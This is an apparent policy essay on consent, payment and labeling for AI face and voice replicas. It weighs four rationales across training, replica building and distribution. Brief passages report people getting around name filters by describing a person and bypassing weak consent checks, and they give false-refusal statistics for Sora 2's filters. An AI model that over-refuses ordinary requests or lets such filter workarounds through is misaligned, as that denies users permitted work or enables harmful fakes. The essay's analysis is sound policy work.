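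On August 17 ByteDance signed an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) describes it as a framework for protecting copyright. ByteDance had also promised stronger safeguards for likenesses, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). The studios own characters and films, but Cruise's face belongs to him, and no performers' union was a party to the agreement.

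Companies that sell voice clones have had more time to develop consent checks, but many are weak. In March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed six firms. Four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, required little more than ticking a box to confirm the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew (2025). Descript made the tester record a spoken statement of consent, but the investigators found that check easy to bypass too.

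ElevenLabs answered that it screens customers, verifies voices for some products and blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, Biometric Update reported. It had expanded its list of blocked voices after New Hampshire voters received a robocall in January 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice using its software. In February 2024, according to GZERO Media, it banned imitations of candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain.

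Some developers also pay for the voices they use. Voice actors can offer clones of their voices in ElevenLabs' library, which accepts only clones that a human has verified, according to the company's *Can I share an AI-generated voice in the Voice Library?* The casting site Voice123 reports that actors set their own rate per 1,000 characters of text. Speechify also licenses the voices of Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow. Ethovox, a company that voice actors own and manage, is building a general voice model under an agreement with SAG-AFTRA that covers consent and pay for the speakers who supply its training data.

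Platforms can look for replicas after people upload them. In October 2025 YouTube began offering creators in its partner program a tool that searches new videos for their face and lets them request the removal of matches. To use it, they must give YouTube an identity document and a short video of themselves.

### Training data

The four rationales lead to different rules at each stage of a product's life, and they differ most over training data. Under the labor rationale, a developer should find out whose performances it is using, pay for them and keep records that prove it. Ethovox comes close to this model, but Sora 2 does not. Sora 2's system card lists publicly available internet material, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers as training data, without describing any payment to the people who appear in it. A speaker who has been paid has no further claim under this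 rationale, so she could not later demand that the developer remove her recordings.

Training a model on someone's recordings doesn't by itself depict her saying anything. Someone who cares about autonomy could therefore allow it, provided the developer prevents the finished model from replicating people who have not agreed. Kirkpatrick's view is stricter, because he objects to software using a person's features as raw material for a new performance. On either view, a person who withdraws consent should be able to have the developer leave her recordings out of the next training run and immediately block the current model from copying her. Developers usually can't remove one voice from a finished model without retraining it, and the methods for removing a voice's influence that need less computation are imperfect.

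The reputation rationale gives no reason to restrict training, since nobody has been misled at that stage. Whether there is market substitution depends on what the developer sells after training. A model that transcribes speech might take no narrator's job even if it learned from thousands of narrators, while a model that reads books aloud might take many jobs from people who are not in its training data. A fee for each training recording would not reach those people. A contribution to a fund for narrators, like the payments advertisers make to the actors' benefit plans, would come closer to compensating them.

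### Building a replica of a named person

Consent matters most under the autonomy rationale. A developer guided by it would ask the person herself, record the uses she agreed to, let her see what others make with her replica, and delete the replica when she withdraws consent. Sora's cameos had most of these features. But Notopoulos gave permission for anyone to do anything, which falls well short of the "reasonably specific description" in the actors' agreements. A developer could instead ask for permission by kind of use, such as comedy, advertising, politics and changes to the body, with the risky kinds off by default.

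The narrow dignity interest supports refusing requests for sexual or degrading replicas unless the person depicted has agreed to that particular use. A developer that agrees with Kirkpatrick that the wrong occurs when somebody makes the fake would apply this rule even to private use.

The reputation rationale gives developers less reason to refuse requests for replicas. A developer could build a replica of almost anyone as long as it labeled the result, although it should still refuse to make fake confessions or fake leaked recordings, which only work if people believe them.

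The labor and market-substitution rationales both call for payment, but the price depends on the skill in the recordings under the first and on the job the replica replaces under the second. Under market substitution, the developer therefore has to ask its customer what the replica is for. It might owe nothing if a voice clone reads a shopping list at home, and hundreds of dollars if the same clone reads an advertisement.

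### Resemblance to somebody nobody named

A user can get around a name filter by describing the person instead. The Next Web reported that testers of Seedance 2.0 could still get "likeness-adjacent" characters, which evoke a real person or a copyrighted figure without reproducing them.

If developers rejected every new face or voice that closely matched one in a database of real ones, they would block many harmless voices. In NPR's test of the Sky voice, around a dozen actresses sounded at least as close to it as Scarlett Johansson did. If each of them could block a voice as similar as Sky, few voices would be left to sell. Developers would also need recordings of everyone they meant to protect, so the database would either leave out most private people or become a very large collection of their biometric data.

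How a voice came to resemble a famous actress's is a better guide than the resemblance itself. Under the autonomy and labor rationales, the voice is acceptable if it belongs to a consenting actress speaking as she normally does, and unacceptable if somebody made it from the famous actress's recordings or told the software to imitate her. A developer can enforce this by keeping its casting notes and checking users' prompts and reference clips. The reputation rationale also requires a check for confusion, because even a coincidental resemblance may mislead listeners. If it might, the developer should disclaim any link to the famous actress, as OpenAI could have done with Sky. Under the market substitution rationale, she has a complaint only if customers buy the voice because they wanted hers, and even then the actress whose voice it is can reply that she is only competing.

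### Distribution

Reputation matters most once a replica leaves the developer's product. Sora and Seedance both attached C2PA metadata, an industry standard for recording how a file was made. Neither this metadata nor an "AI-generated" label shows whether the person in the video agreed, so adding "authorized" or "not authorized" would be more useful. Developers can also use visible marks less over time. OpenAI put them on every Sora video at launch, but by March 2026 it claimed to include them on only "many outputs".

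Respecting a person's autonomy requires giving her a way to find and remove copies of her replica. OpenAI kept internal tools that could trace a video back to Sora, and a person could use a similar tool to search for replicas of herself if the developer gave her access. Deleting the original replica would still leave the copies that other people had downloaded, which is a reason for developers to ask her before making a replica instead of relying on removal afterward.

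The labor and market substitution rationales require developers to track how much a replica is used so that the person copied can be paid. ElevenLabs can pay per character of text because its own servers generate the speech. Developers who release a model for anyone to download can't count its uses, so they would have to charge upfront or accept that the people copied will get nothing from later use.

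### Five requests

These rules can be tested on requests that a developer might receive in an ordinary week.

| Request | Labor | Dignity | Reputation | Market substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clone of a working voice actor for an audiobook | Make it if she has agreed on a price, because her skill is in the recordings | Make it if she approves this kind of book, because she might refuse some texts | Make it with a label, because listeners may think she read it | Make it if she gets about her usual fee, because the clone takes her job |
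| A friend's face in a harmless joke video | Make it, because a face is not work | Ask the friend first, and delete it on request | Make it with a label that survives reposting | Make it, because nobody loses work |
| A labeled replica of a politician in an explainer | Make it, because brief borrowing from speeches is like fair use | Ask first, though a refusal carries little weight in political speech | Make it if the words match the politician's real position | Make it, because nobody would have hired the politician |
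| A dead singer, with the estate's license | Make it and pay the estate, which inherited the value of the singer's work | Make it only if the singer agreed while alive | Make it, and state that the singer never recorded the song | Make it only with something for living singers, who bear the loss |
| An unnamed voice that sounds like a famous actress | Keep it if its real source was paid, and drop it if it came from the actress's recordings | Keep it unless somebody chose it to evoke her | Keep it if the public knows she is not involved | Keep it unless customers use it in place of hiring her |

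A careful developer can meet all four sets of conditions for the audiobook, but the price is harder to settle. A book of 90,000 words has roughly 500,000 characters. If the actor would charge $2,500 to read it herself, she would need $5 for every 1,000 characters to earn the same from her clone. At 10 cents she would earn $50. She may reasonably accept less than $2,500, since the clone takes none of her time, but only if she knows how the rate compares with her fee. A developer could show her the comparison when she sets the rate.

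Only the dignity rationale gives a say to a friend whose photograph a user turns into a video. OpenAI's last rule for Sora took the user's word that the friend had agreed, and compensated for this weak check by limiting what the user could do with the photograph. That approach seems sensible for a joke, where the harm is small and the friend can have the video taken down, but it would be a poor one for an advertisement.

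Most of the argument favors making the politician's explainer, yet developers tend to refuse. OpenAI blocked replicas of public figures who had not made a cameo, and ElevenLabs blocks replicas of election candidates. The First Amendment does not stop a private company from refusing, and developers' caution is understandable after the Biden robocall. But an opt-in rule gives politicians the same power over their critics as the senator's veto. A developer could allow permanently labeled replicas that recite a politician's published words, and refuse invented speech unless a reviewer judges it to be obvious satire. Reviewers would make mistakes, and political videos often need a decision the same day.

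The two rationales differ most when the singer is dead, because the estate's license may not reflect what the singer wanted. OpenAI's promise of control to "public figures and their families" does not settle what happens when a family wants something the person would have hated. A developer could ask the estate for evidence of the singer's wishes, such as a will or an interview, and refuse if it suggests the singer would have objected. If there is no evidence, the dignity rationale would still require the developer to refuse, though most estates would expect it to agree.

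For an unnamed voice, the analysis depends almost entirely on records of how the developer chose it. Those records would also matter under the NO FAKES Act, because its exception for coincidence does not cover famous people.

### One rationale, several, or consent with payment

Adopting a single rationale for everything would give a developer's staff one rule to apply and let users predict the result, but each rationale gives at least one answer that few people would accept. Reputation would be the easiest to apply, because software can label every file without asking anyone, but under reputation alone a label would excuse a pornographic fake of a student. Under labor or market substitution, she would have no grounds for complaint even without a label. Dignity protects her and is the best of the four as a single rule, but it would let a senator block a joke, and it would let a publisher clone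 a narrator's voice for almost nothing if she was desperate enough to agree.

The second possibility is to use a different rationale at each stage: payment for labor in training, consent for named replicas, and a test of public confusion for resemblance and distribution. This fits the way the harms arise, but developers can move work from one stage to another. One company might train a model on fifty hours of a narrator's recordings and owe her a training fee. Another might train on other people and let a customer upload thirty seconds of her voice to clone it. Both sell much the same product, but the second company owes her nothing for training, and its approach is the cheapest if the rule for uploads requires only a ticked box. A stage-by-stage policy works only if the rules at each stage are strict enough that developers gain little by moving work between them.

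The third possibility is to require consent for every replica of a real person, and payment when the replica does paid work. ElevenLabs' library works roughly this way, as did Sora's cameos, though without payment. Consent addresses the dignity complaint, and payment addresses much of the complaints based on labor and market substitution. Developers can also easily add a label for the audience's sake.

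The strongest objection is that developers can't reliably tell who has consented. A criminal can falsely tick a box saying the speaker agreed. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes that the speaker read a new sentence, naming the model, into a live microphone, so that nobody can reuse an old recording. But it acknowledges that a person could generate the sentence with another voice tool. Checking an identity document and a live video is harder to defeat, but it costs more, excludes people without documents, and leaves the developer holding sensitive data on everyone who wanted protection. And no check shows whether a narrator agreed freely or because a publisher would otherwise have dropped her.

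False refusals are the other main drawback. OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters on thousands of prompts that testers had written to defeat them. For sexual content that used a person's likeness, the filters caught 98.4 percent of the videos that broke the rules and passed 97.6 percent of the harmless ones. If a service received a million requests involving likenesses and 10,000 of them were abusive, then at those rates 160 abusive videos would get through and 23,760 harmless requests would be refused. Everyday requests are probably easier to classify than the test prompts, so the number of false refusals may be much lower. OpenAI published no such figures for ordinary misuse of a likeness, such as the videos of Cranston.

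Consent with payment still seems the best of the three, if developers verify users more strictly for riskier uses. An unverified user might be allowed to make a labeled joke about a friend, but nothing sexual, political or commercial. A verified narrator could license her voice for books at a price she chose. Labeled commentary about politicians and other public figures would need an exception, because a strict consent rule doesn't work there. Developers would still have to pay separately for training, since asking every speaker in a vast collection of recordings for consent may be impossible. At $50 an hour, 100,000 hours of speech would cost $5 million, which a large company could easily afford but a university laboratory could not. A collective license with fees based on revenue would reduce that disparity.

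Consent and payment also do nothing for actors who lose work to someone else's licensed replica. A developer could contribute to a fund for these actors, but that would put it at a disadvantage if its competitors did not, so a union contract or a law would have to set the contribution for all developers.
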